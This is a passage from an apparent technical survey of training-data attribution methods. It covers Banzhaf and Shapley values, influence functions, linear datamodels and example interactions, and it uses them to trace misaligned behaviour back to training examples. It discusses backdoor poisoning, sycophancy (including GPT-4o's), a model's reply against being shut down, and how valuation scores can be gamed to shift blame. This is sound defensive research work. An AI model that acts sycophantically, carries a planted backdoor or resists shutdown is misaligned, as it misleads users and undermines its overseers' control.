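In the five-example game, the Banzhaf values add up to 1.875, although the behaviour score never exceeds 1. The sum can exceed 1 because each value is the probability that an example is pivotal, and several examples can be pivotal at once. When exactly three of the replies are in the training set, those three are pivotal, and when exactly two are in it, the three left out are pivotal. The total is the average number of pivotal examples over the 32 possible training sets, counting both included and left-out examples.

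Rescaling Banzhaf values so that they add up to 1, as researchers on voting did for decades, can make an example seem less influential when its Banzhaf value has risen. The following case is adapted from Felsenthal and Machover, with training examples in place of voters. A fine-tuning set contains three flattering replies and one irrelevant example, and the model becomes sycophantic if it is trained on at least three flattering replies. Each flattering reply has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, or 1/3 after rescaling. The developer then swaps the irrelevant example for a fourth flattering reply. The Banzhaf value of each original reply rises to 3/8, since there are now more ways for it to complete a group of three, but the rescaled value falls to 1/4. The Shapley value also falls from 1/3 to 1/4, so someone who read either of these shares as influence would conclude that the original replies had become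 less dangerous.

Shapley values can satisfy the efficiency axiom and still summarise v poorly. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that n values cannot capture the scores of 2<sup>n</sup> training sets. For five examples, v consists of 31 numbers once the score of the empty set is fixed at zero, but there are only five Shapley values. Very different games can therefore share the same values, as the games with thresholds of one to five do. In practice, developers who pick the examples with the highest Shapley values sometimes end up with a training set no better than a random one. Tian and colleagues trace this to scores that combine many skills, such as accuracy on a varied test set, because the highest values may then all belong to examples that teach the same skill. They find that Shapley values are much more informative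 when the score is whether the model gets one particular test item right. A disposition score averaged over dozens of prompts is more like accuracy on a varied test set.

### Noise between training runs

In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Data Shapley, which uses Shapley values to rate training data. They estimate the values by sampling, because retraining on every subset is infeasible. The procedure, as *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes it, puts the training data in a random order, adds the examples one by one, and records how much the score changes each time. After many orders, the average change for each example approximates its Shapley value. Additions late in an order usually make little difference, so the procedure saves time by cutting each order short and counting the remaining contributions as zero. The threshold for stopping needs some care, because in the five-example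 game the first two replies in any order contribute nothing. A rule that stopped at the first negligible change would never reach the reply that makes the model sycophantic.

Sampling error shrinks as the number of orders grows, but training itself is also random. Wang and Jia tested the effect of this randomness on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They estimated the values of 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. They compared the resulting rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average agreement between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. With the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings, fewer than 10% of the images near the top in one run stayed there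 in all the others, so an explanation of the classifier based on either ranking would have changed with each run.

Wang and Jia explain the Banzhaf value's advantage by its safety margin. This is the smallest disturbance to the scores that could reverse the ranking of two examples whose average marginal contributions differ by at least τ at every coalition size. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in v(S) over all 2<sup>n</sup> training sets. The margin is τ for the leave-one-out effect, less than (n − 1)τ for the Shapley value and 2<sup>n/2−1</sup>τ for the Banzhaf value, the largest of any semivalue. For 20 examples, the margins are τ, about 13τ and 512τ. A disturbance affects a ranking most when it changes the scores of coalitions that the method weights heavily, and the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally.

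The exponential growth is a smaller advantage than it looks, because the total noise also grows. If every score is off by σ, the total noise is 2<sup>n/2</sup>σ, so the Banzhaf ranking is safe as long as σ is less than τ/2. This is still an advantage, since the total noise soon outgrows the other two margins. A bigger limitation for misaligned behaviour is that the guarantee requires the two examples to differ at every coalition size, while a sharp threshold makes harmful and harmless examples look alike in most training sets. In the five-example game, replacing A with an irrelevant example matters only when exactly two of the other flattering replies are present. At every other size the two examples are equivalent, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

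The Banzhaf value also takes fewer training runs to estimate. A researcher trains models on random subsets of the data, including each example half the time. The estimate for an example is the mean score of the models trained with it minus the mean score of those trained without it. Every run contributes to every example's estimate, so the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of n. Retraining separately for each example would take about n times as many. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue can be written as a difference of this kind. Fitting a linear datamodel to the same random subsets gives the same values in the limit of many subsets.

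In the hypothetical case of 500 planted documents and a threshold of 250, it would take about 3,100 training runs for each document's average effect of 0.036 to reach twice its standard error. The same runs could be used to estimate the effects of all 500 documents. That many runs would be feasible for a small fine-tuning job, but not for pretraining.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Wang and Jia flipped the labels of 10% of the examples in each of 13 datasets and checked whether the mislabelled ones received the lowest values. They scored each method from 0 to 1, where flagging examples at random would score about 0.1. Data Banzhaf came first on six of the datasets. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.22, which is better than Data Shapley's 0.15 but still low. On a fraud dataset, Data Shapley scored 0.65 and Data Banzhaf 0.47.

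### Values from a single training run

All of these estimates require repeated training, and they describe what a training procedure tends to produce. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates values for one particular model while it trains. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, works on one update at a time. It scores each subset of the update's batch by how much the loss on a chosen test text would have changed if only that subset had contributed to the update. These scores determine a Shapley value for each example in the batch, and an example's total value is the sum of its values over all the updates.

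Since each update is small, a first-order approximation is fairly accurate, with a relative error generally below 10% in their tests. The value of example z at step t is then

−η<sub>t</sub> ∇ℓ(w<sub>t</sub>, test) · ∇ℓ(w<sub>t</sub>, z),

where η<sub>t</sub> is the learning rate, ℓ is the loss and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The product is large when learning from z moves the parameters in the direction that also reduces the loss on the test text. In its ideal form TracIn, one of the gradient methods in the backdoor tests of Li and colleagues, uses the same formula.

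Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, trained on the Pile, a large public collection of texts. The first-order version added almost nothing to the training time. A more accurate second-order version, which accounts for interactions within a batch, roughly doubled it. By the second-order values, about 16% of the texts made the model worse at predicting held-out text. After removing those texts, they needed about 25% fewer training steps to reach the same loss.

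In the first-order approximation, the score of a subset is the sum of one term per example, so an example adds the same amount to any subset. Its Shapley value, Banzhaf value and leave-one-out effect for that step are therefore equal. The second-order version adds interactions between pairs of examples, which lower the value of an example with many near-copies in its batch. The Shapley and Banzhaf values still agree because each of the other examples is present half the time in both averages, so the choice between them hardly matters at this scale.

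In-Run Data Shapley is fast because it takes the actual sequence of models as given. It ignores how removing an early example would have slightly changed every later model, which would have changed the effects of later examples. If a behaviour emerges only after the model has seen many examples over hundreds of steps, adding up the small effects of each step can be a poor guide to what would have happened with fewer of those examples.

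Wang and colleagues derived their formula for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training algorithm, but developers mostly train language models with Adam, which rescales each update according to the gradients of earlier steps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated Shapley values by retraining under each algorithm and found almost no correlation between the two sets of values (0.058). They conclude that an example's value depends on the training algorithm. That may well be true, but the correlation alone is weak evidence for it, because Shapley rankings from runs of the same algorithm agreed no better in Wang and Jia's experiment. Comparing two Adam runs would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

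Ding and colleagues' other results are more convincing. They used a version of the formula adapted to Adam to predict the effect of individual examples on a single Adam update. The predictions had a correlation of 0.999 with the actual effects, compared with 0.843 for the SGD formula. They also fine-tuned a small language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Removing the 10% of examples with the lowest values gave an accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after removing 10% at random and 85.6% after removing the 10% with the highest values. The method slowed training by only about 5%. These experiments used models of up to 124 million parameters and measured ordinary accuracy or loss, so it is unknown how well the method traces sycophancy or deception in a large model.

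### How the choice of score changes the values

Every value in this family depends on v, which can usually be defined in more than one reasonable way. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, identify several choices that don't affect the developer's final model but can change the values a great deal.

Averaging over training sets requires a decision about how to treat very small ones. The Shapley value gives them a lot of weight, but many training procedures make little sense with so little data. One widely used software package ignores training sets of fewer than five examples by default. In fine-tuning, an analyst has to decide whether a model trained on 60 examples should get a single pass through them or as many updates as a model trained on 6,000. Diehl and Wilson varied the size below which they counted a model as untrained, up to 10%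 of the dataset. On a credit dataset, this choice could shift the median example's Shapley value by about five times the average value. Banzhaf rankings were much more stable, because so few of the possible training sets are small.

Another choice is the scale of the score. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as taking the square root of an error, keeps the ranking of models the same but can change the ranking of examples. Banzhaf values were about as sensitive to this as Shapley values. Leave-one-out rankings do not change, because they depend only on comparing models that each lack one example.

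Scores for misaligned behaviour often involve a cut-off, which can have the same effect. Suppose a model shows a behaviour on 12% of prompts when trained on example X alone and on 4% when trained on example Y alone, and adding a third example, Z, raises these rates to 50% and 70% respectively. If v is the rate itself, Y's value is 6 percentage points higher than X's on both the Banzhaf and the Shapley measure. If v is instead 1 when the rate exceeds 10% and 0 otherwise, which is the cut-off Nautiyal uses, X's value is 0.5 higher than Y's, because X alone passes the cut-off and Y alone does not, while both pass it when combined with Z. An auditor could therefore blame either example, depending on the choice of v, without making an error in the calculation.

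Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, measured how often such reversals happen with real data. They calculated values for eight datasets using two standard measures of classifier performance, accuracy and the F1 score, and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For Shapley values, the agreement was 0.95 on one dataset, but −0.19 on data about Titanic passengers and −0.47 on the credit data. Agreement was higher for Banzhaf values on seven of the eight datasets, including 0.94 on the Titanic data and 0.87 on the credit data. The exception was the Pol dataset, where agreement was 0.40 for Banzhaf values and 0.67 for Shapley.

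A developer may also want to combine several scores, such as a model's helpfulness and its harmlessness. All semivalues are linear, so an example's value for a weighted combination of scores is the same weighted combination of its values for each score. Tamine and colleagues use this to work out how far the weights can change before the ranking of examples changes, without further retraining.

Diehl and Wilson worry about deliberate abuse as well as honest disagreement. They show that, for several families of plausible scores, an analyst can efficiently find the one that most favours a chosen group of examples. A company under investigation could use this to shift blame from its own data to a contractor's, and each step of its analysis would look reasonable. An honest auditor can use the same search to report the most and least favourable values a group receives across all defensible scores.

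## Why adding up single-example scores fails for groups

Developers usually remove training examples in groups, such as everything from one contractor or everything a filter has flagged, and they want to know beforehand how this will change the model. The usual estimate is the sum of the removed examples' individual scores. The methods in the software library *Bergson* (2026), for instance, assume that the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of their leave-one-out effects.

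Adding up single-example scores can go badly wrong, as the five-example game shows. The next table compares the sums of three kinds of score with the true fall in the behaviour score v when a developer removes some of the five flattering replies from the full set.

| Replies removed | True effect | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
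| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.875 |

Summed Banzhaf values predict that removing two replies will eliminate most of the misaligned behaviour, but removing two has no effect. Removing three ends the behaviour, although summed leave-one-out effects predict no change.

No other set of scores would get every row right. Removing any two of A, B and C changes nothing, so each pair of scores would have to add up to 0, which is only possible if all three scores are 0. But removing all three examples has an effect of 1, so the three scores would also have to add up to 1. Better estimates of the single-example scores would not help, because the error comes from adding them.

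### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. The derivation shows why single-example scores are added together.

Give each training example i a weight w<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 if the example is in the training set as usual and 0 if it is absent. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the total weighted loss,

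Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> ℓ(z<sub>i</sub>, θ),

where ℓ(z<sub>i</sub>, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example z<sub>i</sub>. At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> ∇ℓ(z<sub>i</sub>, θ) = 0.

Now raise the weight of one example by a small amount ε. This adds ε∇ℓ(z<sub>i</sub>, θ) to the left-hand side, and the parameters have to move by some Δθ to bring it back to zero. Moving them changes the left-hand side by approximately HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the minimum. The two changes must cancel, so

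Δθ = −ε H<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ(z<sub>i</sub>, θ).

The last step is to ask what this movement does to the behaviour. If f(θ) is a smooth measure of the behaviour, it changes by ∇f(θ) · Δθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of example i:

influence of i = −∇f(θ)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ(z<sub>i</sub>, θ).

Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted change in the behaviour is minus this quantity. The prediction extrapolates from a small ε to this much larger change in weight.

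The same steps apply to a group, with several weights changing at once. The members' gradients add up, and the same H<sup>−1</sup> multiplies the total, so under the formula the group's influence is exactly the sum of its members' influences. This is true only because the formula uses the slope and curvature at the original model. When a developer actually removes a group, the curvature changes too, and each example's effect depends on which others have already been removed.

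The behaviour measure also has to be smooth in θ. The share of answers that a grader marks as misaligned is not smooth, so researchers usually use a substitute such as the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. Anthropic did this with the reply about not wanting to be shut down.

### Four ways to estimate influence

Gradient similarity, the crudest approach, leaves out the Hessian and uses only the dot product of the example's gradient and the behaviour's gradient. TracIn and the first-order version of In-Run Data Shapley do the same.

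EK-FAC keeps the Hessian but approximates it. The full matrix for a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> entries. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with much smaller matrices, which are easy to invert. Anthropic's researchers used it on models of that size. They found that a small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical answer, though any one passage still had little influence.

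TRAK treats the trained network as a linear classifier whose inputs are the gradients, because the influence formula is easy to calculate for such a classifier. It first compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers by random projection, and averages the results over several trained models to reduce noise.

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC method calculates the derivative exactly. It works backwards through every update of the training run and records how each example's weight affected the final measurement. The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model and has to be repeated for every new measurement. A disposition score averaged over many prompts is a single number, so one calculation should be enough if the score is smooth. The training procedure also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the example weights, and many standard procedures have to be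 modified to do so.

MAGIC gets the derivative right, so any error in its predictions comes from treating the effect of a group as a sum. The other three methods can also get the derivative wrong, which makes the source of their errors harder to identify.

### Early tests on groups

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues found that adding up influences worked better than they had expected. They trained logistic regression models, a simple kind of classifier, on five datasets. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each with between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group. Most groups consisted of similar examples, chosen to make the sums fail. The rank correlation between the summed influences and the true effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99.

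The sums were poor estimates of size, however, and usually too small. Koh and colleagues explain this with the case of k identical copies of one training example. To a close approximation, which is exact for squared-error loss,

true effect of removing all k copies = sum of their influences / (1 − kh),

where h measures how strongly each copy holds the model's fit in place. Suppose there are ten copies and h is 0.09. Removing one copy has 1.1 times the effect that its influence predicts, because the other nine still hold the fit. Removing all ten has ten times the predicted effect.

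The correction factor depends on how much similar data is left after a group is removed, so it varies between groups, and summed scores can rank them wrongly. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the correlation between predicted and true effects breaks down, including some in which the two have opposite signs. They could not explain why the correlation held up so much better on real datasets. These results are also weak evidence about language models, because logistic regression has a single best solution and large neural networks do not. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, improved the estimates for linear models by adding second-order terms.

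### Linear datamodels

One can also skip the derivatives and fit a sum directly to the results of retraining. A linear datamodel predicts the behaviour score as

v(S) ≈ β<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> β<sub>i</sub>,

with one fixed coefficient for each example. Researchers train models on many random subsets and choose the coefficients that give the smallest average squared error. The team that introduced datamodels in 2022 trained around a million models to do this.

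*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) derives the best coefficients. Suppose each example is in the training set with probability p, independently of the others. Then β<sub>i</sub> is the average change in the score from including example i, over these random training sets. At p = 0.5 this is the Banzhaf value, although the paper does not use the term.

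Their proof uses harmonic analysis, which rewrites v as a sum of separate terms: a constant, one term for each example, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on. Over random training sets these terms are uncorrelated. The best linear fit therefore keeps the constant and the single-example terms and drops all the others. The average squared error that remains is the total weight of the dropped terms,

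Σ<sub>|T|≥2</sub> c<sub>T</sub><sup>2</sup>,

where c<sub>T</sub> is the coefficient of the term for group T. These terms are the interactions, the part of the behaviour that no assignment of scores to single examples can capture.

In the five-example game at p = 0.5, the single-example terms account for 70% of the variation in v and interactions account for the other 30%. The best linear datamodel is −0.4375 plus 0.375 for each flattering reply:

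| Replies in the training set | Number of such training sets | True v | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.44 |

The prediction is furthest off for the empty set and the full set. They have little effect on the fit because each is only one of 32 training sets, but the developer trained on the full set.

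The Banzhaf values, which were useless for predicting removals from the full training set, do much better for a random training set, the case they were fitted to. Suppose a developer starts from a random training set and removes whichever of A and B it contains. On average this lowers v by 0.375. The two Banzhaf values add up to 0.75, and each reply is present only half the time, so the predicted drop is also 0.375. For A, B and C, the true average drop is 0.5 and the predicted drop is 0.5625.

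### An exponential gap

The discrepancy can be enormous even on average. Saunshi and colleagues consider a model that classifies a test image correctly if and only if it has trained on more than half of a set of M closely related images. This is simple majority rule. Each image is in the training set with probability p, which is above 0.5, so there is usually a comfortable majority and a single image is hardly ever pivotal. They find that the average effect of removing k of these images exceeds the sum of the individual effects by a factor of at least

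(2(1 − p))<sup>−(k−1)</sup> / k.

At p = 0.9 this is 5<sup>k−1</sup>/k, which grows exponentially with group size. The derivation uses approximations, so the formula is more useful as a guide to the growth than as an exact bound. For M = 100 and k = 10, it gives a factor of about 195,000, while a direct calculation gives about 150,000.

An error by a factor that large can still be too small to matter. Removing ten of the 100 images lowers the chance of a correct answer by only about 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, and the sum of the individual effects is even smaller, so the difference between them is negligible. But removing 50 of the images makes a majority impossible, so the model goes from almost certainly right to certainly wrong, even though the 50 individual effects add up to only about 10<sup>−21</sup>.

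### Why sums often work anyway

Linear datamodels nevertheless fit many real predictions well. Saunshi and colleagues explain this by noise stability, which is how similar v tends to be for two overlapping training sets. Draw one random training set, then make a second by keeping each example's status (in or out) with probability ρ and drawing it again otherwise. The noise stability is the average product of the two scores:

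h(ρ) = Σ<sub>T</sub> c<sub>T</sub><sup>2</sup> ρ<sup>|T|</sup>.

Since ρ is below 1, the terms for large groups shrink fastest. If h(ρ) is nevertheless close to its maximum, h(1), those terms cannot have had much weight to begin with. Precisely, the interactions' share of the total weight is at most

(1 − h(ρ)/h(1)) / (1 − ρ<sup>2</sup>).

A well-trained model's performance should be stable in this sense, because a model learns much the same things from two large random samples of the same data. Saunshi and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers on random halves of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with 12,000 training runs for each of three values of ρ. They estimated that interactions made up less than a tenth of the total weight for almost half of 1,000 test images. The linear fit was best for images the models classified confidently, whether rightly or wrongly, and much worse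 for borderline ones.

This is only weak reassurance, because the total weight includes the constant term. A score that hardly ever changes is very stable, and a linear datamodel fits it well just by predicting the average. In the five-example game with p = 0.9, the model is sycophantic 99% of the time. Interactions then make up less than 1% of the total weight but account for about seven-eighths of the variation in v, which is what a developer needs to predict to change the behaviour.

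Effects can become additive when measured on the right scale. The datamodel researchers fitted a margin rather than the probability of a correct answer. This margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to that of its strongest rival. Saunshi and colleagues show why a scale of this kind helps. If the probability v follows an S-shaped logistic curve as related examples accumulate, its log-odds, log(v/(1 − v)), rise in a straight line, so adding up the examples' effects is exact.

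Suppose 120 flattering replies each add 0.05 to the log-odds that a model flatters a user, starting from −3. With all 120, the log-odds are 3 and the model flatters users 95% of the time. Removing 60 replies lowers the log-odds to 0 and the rate to 50%, a drop of 45 percentage points. Removing a single reply lowers the rate by only 0.23 points, so multiplying that effect by 60 predicts a drop of about 14 points. Adding the effects in log-odds and then converting the total to a rate gives the right answer.

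The log-odds are not always the right scale, though. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama backdoor levels off at a success rate of 86%, so its log-odds also level off, at about 1.8. The quantity that changes linearly for that curve is log(−log(rate/0.86)), which nobody would choose without first seeing the curve. No change of scale can make the five-example game additive, because its score takes only two values.

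### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which assumes additivity. They draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each, and add up the method's scores for the examples in each subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' measured results, averaged over many test prompts.

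Noise between training runs lowers the LDS of even a perfect method. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) estimated that for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the variance between random seeds was typically 3.4 times the variance between subsets. By their formula, a method that predicted the average result perfectly would reach a correlation of about 0.48 with one training run per subset and 0.77 with five. For two language models, the variance ratios were much lower, at 0.19 and 0.39. Correcting for the noise let them match the usual five-seed estimates with a fifth to a half of the training runs.

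Recent results cover a wide range:

| Method | Model and training | Data left out at random | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, instruction tuning | 1% | 0.97 |
| EK-FAC | GPT-2 small, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 50% | 0.46 |
| STRIDE | Models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, pretraining | 70% | 0.16–0.18 |

These figures are not directly comparable. Ilyas and Engstrom predict the behaviour of one particular model, which avoids the noise that Vary and colleagues describe, and they left out far less data. In their comparison, existing methods reached about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's scores also fell as the share of data left out rose from 1% to 20%. Because MAGIC's derivatives are exact, Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the decline to curvature, which makes a linear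 approximation made at the full training set less accurate as more data is removed.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing gradients with respect to the model's parameters. For each of many random subsets of the training data, it learns a small adjustment to a fixed model's internal activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. It then applies each adjustment to a test prompt, records the change in loss, and looks for a small number of training examples whose scores add up to those changes. This took about 10 hours on the 1.38-billion-parameter model, while AirRep, the strongest competing method, would have needed an estimated 116. AirRep scored between 0.14 and 0.16 on the three smaller models. On four fine-tuning datasets, STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.40, ahead of AirRep on two and behind it on two.

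The best LDS in that comparison, 0.17, means that the sums explain only about 3% of the variation in how the subsets rank. Training noise may account for some of the unexplained variation. Dagli and colleagues also warn that additivity may fail for memorised text or under extreme shifts in the data. STRIDE would be a poor tool for detecting such failures, because its training objective penalises adjustments with non-additive effects. Removing that penalty lowered its LDS on the smallest model from 0.16 to 0.10.

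### Random subsets and chosen groups

Even a very high LDS does not show that a method can predict the effect of removing a particular group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples carry a backdoor. A random half of the data will contain about 250 of them, give or take 20. A subset that leaves out a random 1% will contain about 495. Neither kind of subset will leave out all 500, which is the case the developer is asking about. If 100 examples are enough for the backdoor, it will work in every model trained on these subsets, and the LDS will depend on small fluctuations in that behaviour.

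The five-example game illustrates the same point. If each flattering reply has an even chance of being in a subset, the Banzhaf values achieve a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the true outcomes, which is excellent by the standards of the table above. But the same values predict that removing two replies has an effect of 0.75, when the true effect is 0. Rank correlation ignores the size of the predictions, so the Shapley values, or any other five equal positive numbers, would also get 0.90.

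The LDS also tests only the sums of single-example scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two very different functions v can have the same single-example scores and therefore the same additive predictions. The paper fits a nonlinear datamodel and directly tests its predictions for whole subsets.

Removing a chosen group and retraining comes closer to what developers need to know. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) does this with the brittleness test, which it uses alongside the LDS. The test removes the examples a method scores highest until the model's prediction flips, and better methods need fewer removals. It starts from the full training set and removes examples that are likely to work together, so it can reveal a threshold that random subsets would miss. But it requires new training runs for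 every prediction and every method, whereas one collection of models trained on random subsets can be used to evaluate any number of methods.

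## Redundant and complementary training examples

The smallest group for which adding up scores can fail is a pair. The interaction of two training examples i and j is

v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅),

where v(∅) is the behaviour score with neither example in the training set. It is the effect of adding both examples minus the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose training on either of two flattering replies is enough to make a model sycophantic. Its sycophancy score is 0 with neither reply and 1 with one or both, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The replies are redundant, because each adds nothing once the other is present. If the model becomes sycophantic only after training on both, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 and the replies are complementary. OpenAI suspected a similar combined effect in 2025, when GPT-4o became sycophantic after several changes that had each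 looked beneficial. An interaction of 0 means the separate effects add up.

The interaction usually depends on what else is in the training set. With a coalition S of other examples present, it is v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S). In the five-example game, A and B interact differently depending on how many of C, D and E are present:

| Other replies present | Number of such coalitions | v with neither A nor B | v with one of them | v with both | Interaction |
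|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pairwise Banzhaf interaction index averages the interaction between two examples over all coalitions of the other examples. For A and B the index is 0, because the interaction is +1 in three of the eight coalitions and −1 in another three. The index would be −0.25 with a threshold of two replies and +0.25 with a threshold of four. An index of 0 can therefore mean that two examples never interact or that their interactions cancel out.

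In one experiment in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, the interaction between two groups of training examples changed sign during training. The examples were arithmetic expressions with two to five operators. The researchers split the expressions of each length into two random halves, which made eight groups, and trained models on all 256 combinations of groups with three random seeds. Around the time the models learned to solve five-operator problems, the two halves of the five-operator data were complementary. By the end of training they were redundant, with an interaction index of about −0.20 on an accuracy score between 0 and 1. Either half was probably enough to teach the skill by the end, but not by the earlier point. Interactions accounted for up to 66% of the variation in accuracy during training and about 22% at the end.

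### Interactions in larger groups

Let z<sub>i</sub> be 1 if example i is in the training set and 0 if it is not. Every behaviour score has exactly one multilinear expansion,

v = a<sub>∅</sub> + Σ a<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub> + Σ a<sub>ij</sub>z<sub>i</sub>z<sub>j</sub> + Σ a<sub>ijk</sub>z<sub>i</sub>z<sub>j</sub>z<sub>k</sub> + …,

with one term for each group of examples. A term contributes only when its whole group is present. The coefficient of a pair is the interaction defined above, and the coefficient of any group T is

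a<sub>T</sub> = Σ<sub>R⊆T</sub> (−1)<sup>|T|−|R|</sup> v(R),

which is the part of v(T) that the terms for smaller groups leave unexplained.

In the five-example game, single replies and pairs have coefficients of 0. Each group of three has a coefficient of 1, each group of four has −3, and the group of five has 6. The negative coefficients correct for double counting. Four replies contain four groups of three, so their coefficients add up to 4, and the −3 brings the score back to 1.

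The interaction degree of v is the size of the largest group whose coefficient is not 0. It is five in this game. A linear datamodel has degree at most one, and a quadratic datamodel, which adds a coefficient for every pair, has degree at most two.

Pairwise coefficients do not always improve predictions. The multilinear expansion measures effects starting from an empty training set, whereas the harmonic analysis of Saunshi and colleagues averages them over random training sets. By the second measure, with p = 0.5, interactions account for 30% of the variation in the five-example game. About 16% comes from groups of three, about 14% from the group of five, and none from pairs. A quadratic datamodel would therefore predict the game no better than a linear one, despite its ten additional coefficients.

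### Second-order influence

Some researchers use gradients instead of retraining to estimate interactions between examples. The ordinary influence function approximates the change in parameters as proportional to the change in the examples' weights, and the change in behaviour as proportional to the change in parameters.

Basu and colleagues refine the estimate of how the parameters move by adding a term that compares the curvature of the loss on the removed group with its curvature on the whole training set. If the loss curves more sharply on the group than on the rest of the data, the parameters move further after the group's removal than the ordinary formula predicts. The correction grows with the square of the group's share of the data, so it is negligible for one example and large for half the training set. In logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correction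 improved the correlation with retraining results by more than 55% when half the data was removed. In a small neural network, neither the ordinary nor the corrected estimates correlated significantly with retraining results.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, improve the other approximation, which concerns how the behaviour responds to the parameters. Let f be a smooth measure of the behaviour and H<sub>f</sub> the matrix of its second derivatives. Removing example i moves the parameters by approximately u<sub>i</sub> = H<sup>−1</sup>∇ℓ(z<sub>i</sub>, θ), and removing a group T moves them by the sum of these movements, u<sub>T</sub>. The predicted change in f is then

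∇f<sup>T</sup>u<sub>T</sub> + ½ u<sub>T</sub><sup>T</sup>H<sub>f</sub>u<sub>T</sub>.

The left-hand term is the usual sum of the examples' individual influences. The added quadratic term equals half the sum of κ(i, j) = u<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>H<sub>f</sub>u<sub>j</sub> over all ordered pairs in the group, including each example paired with itself.

In the earlier case of 120 flattering replies, removing 60 of them lowers the rate of flattery by 45 percentage points, but their individual effects add up to only about 14 points. With the log-odds of flattery as the model's only parameter, adding the quadratic term raises the prediction to about 32 points. But the quadratic term can also make the prediction too large. When all 120 replies are removed, the predicted drop is 101 points, although the rate was only 95% to begin with.

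Heo and colleagues use a loss as f, which reverses the sign of the interaction. In the usual case, κ is positive when two examples push the model in directions that affect the loss in the same way, so a positive κ means redundancy. For logistic regression with two classes they derive

κ(a, b) = (p<sub>a</sub> − y<sub>a</sub>)(p<sub>b</sub> − y<sub>b</sub>) × similarity of x<sub>a</sub> and x<sub>b</sub>,

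where x is an example's input, y is its label (0 or 1), p is the model's predicted probability of label 1, and the similarity is a weighted inner product. The error p − y is negative for examples labelled 1 and positive for examples labelled 0. Similar examples with the same label are therefore redundant. Similar examples with different labels are complementary, because together they show the model where the boundary between the classes lies. Much the same holds for deep classifiers, where the gradients of the model's outputs replace the inputs.

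This result may be relevant to backdoors, although Heo and colleagues do not discuss them. In Li and colleagues' harder backdoor test, the same trigger appeared with wrong answers in one context and right answers in another. Training on similar prompts with different answers can teach a model to restrict a behaviour to one context. The examples with wrong answers and those with right answers could then be complementary if the score measures how well the model distinguishes the contexts, even though they oppose each other if it measures only wrong answers.

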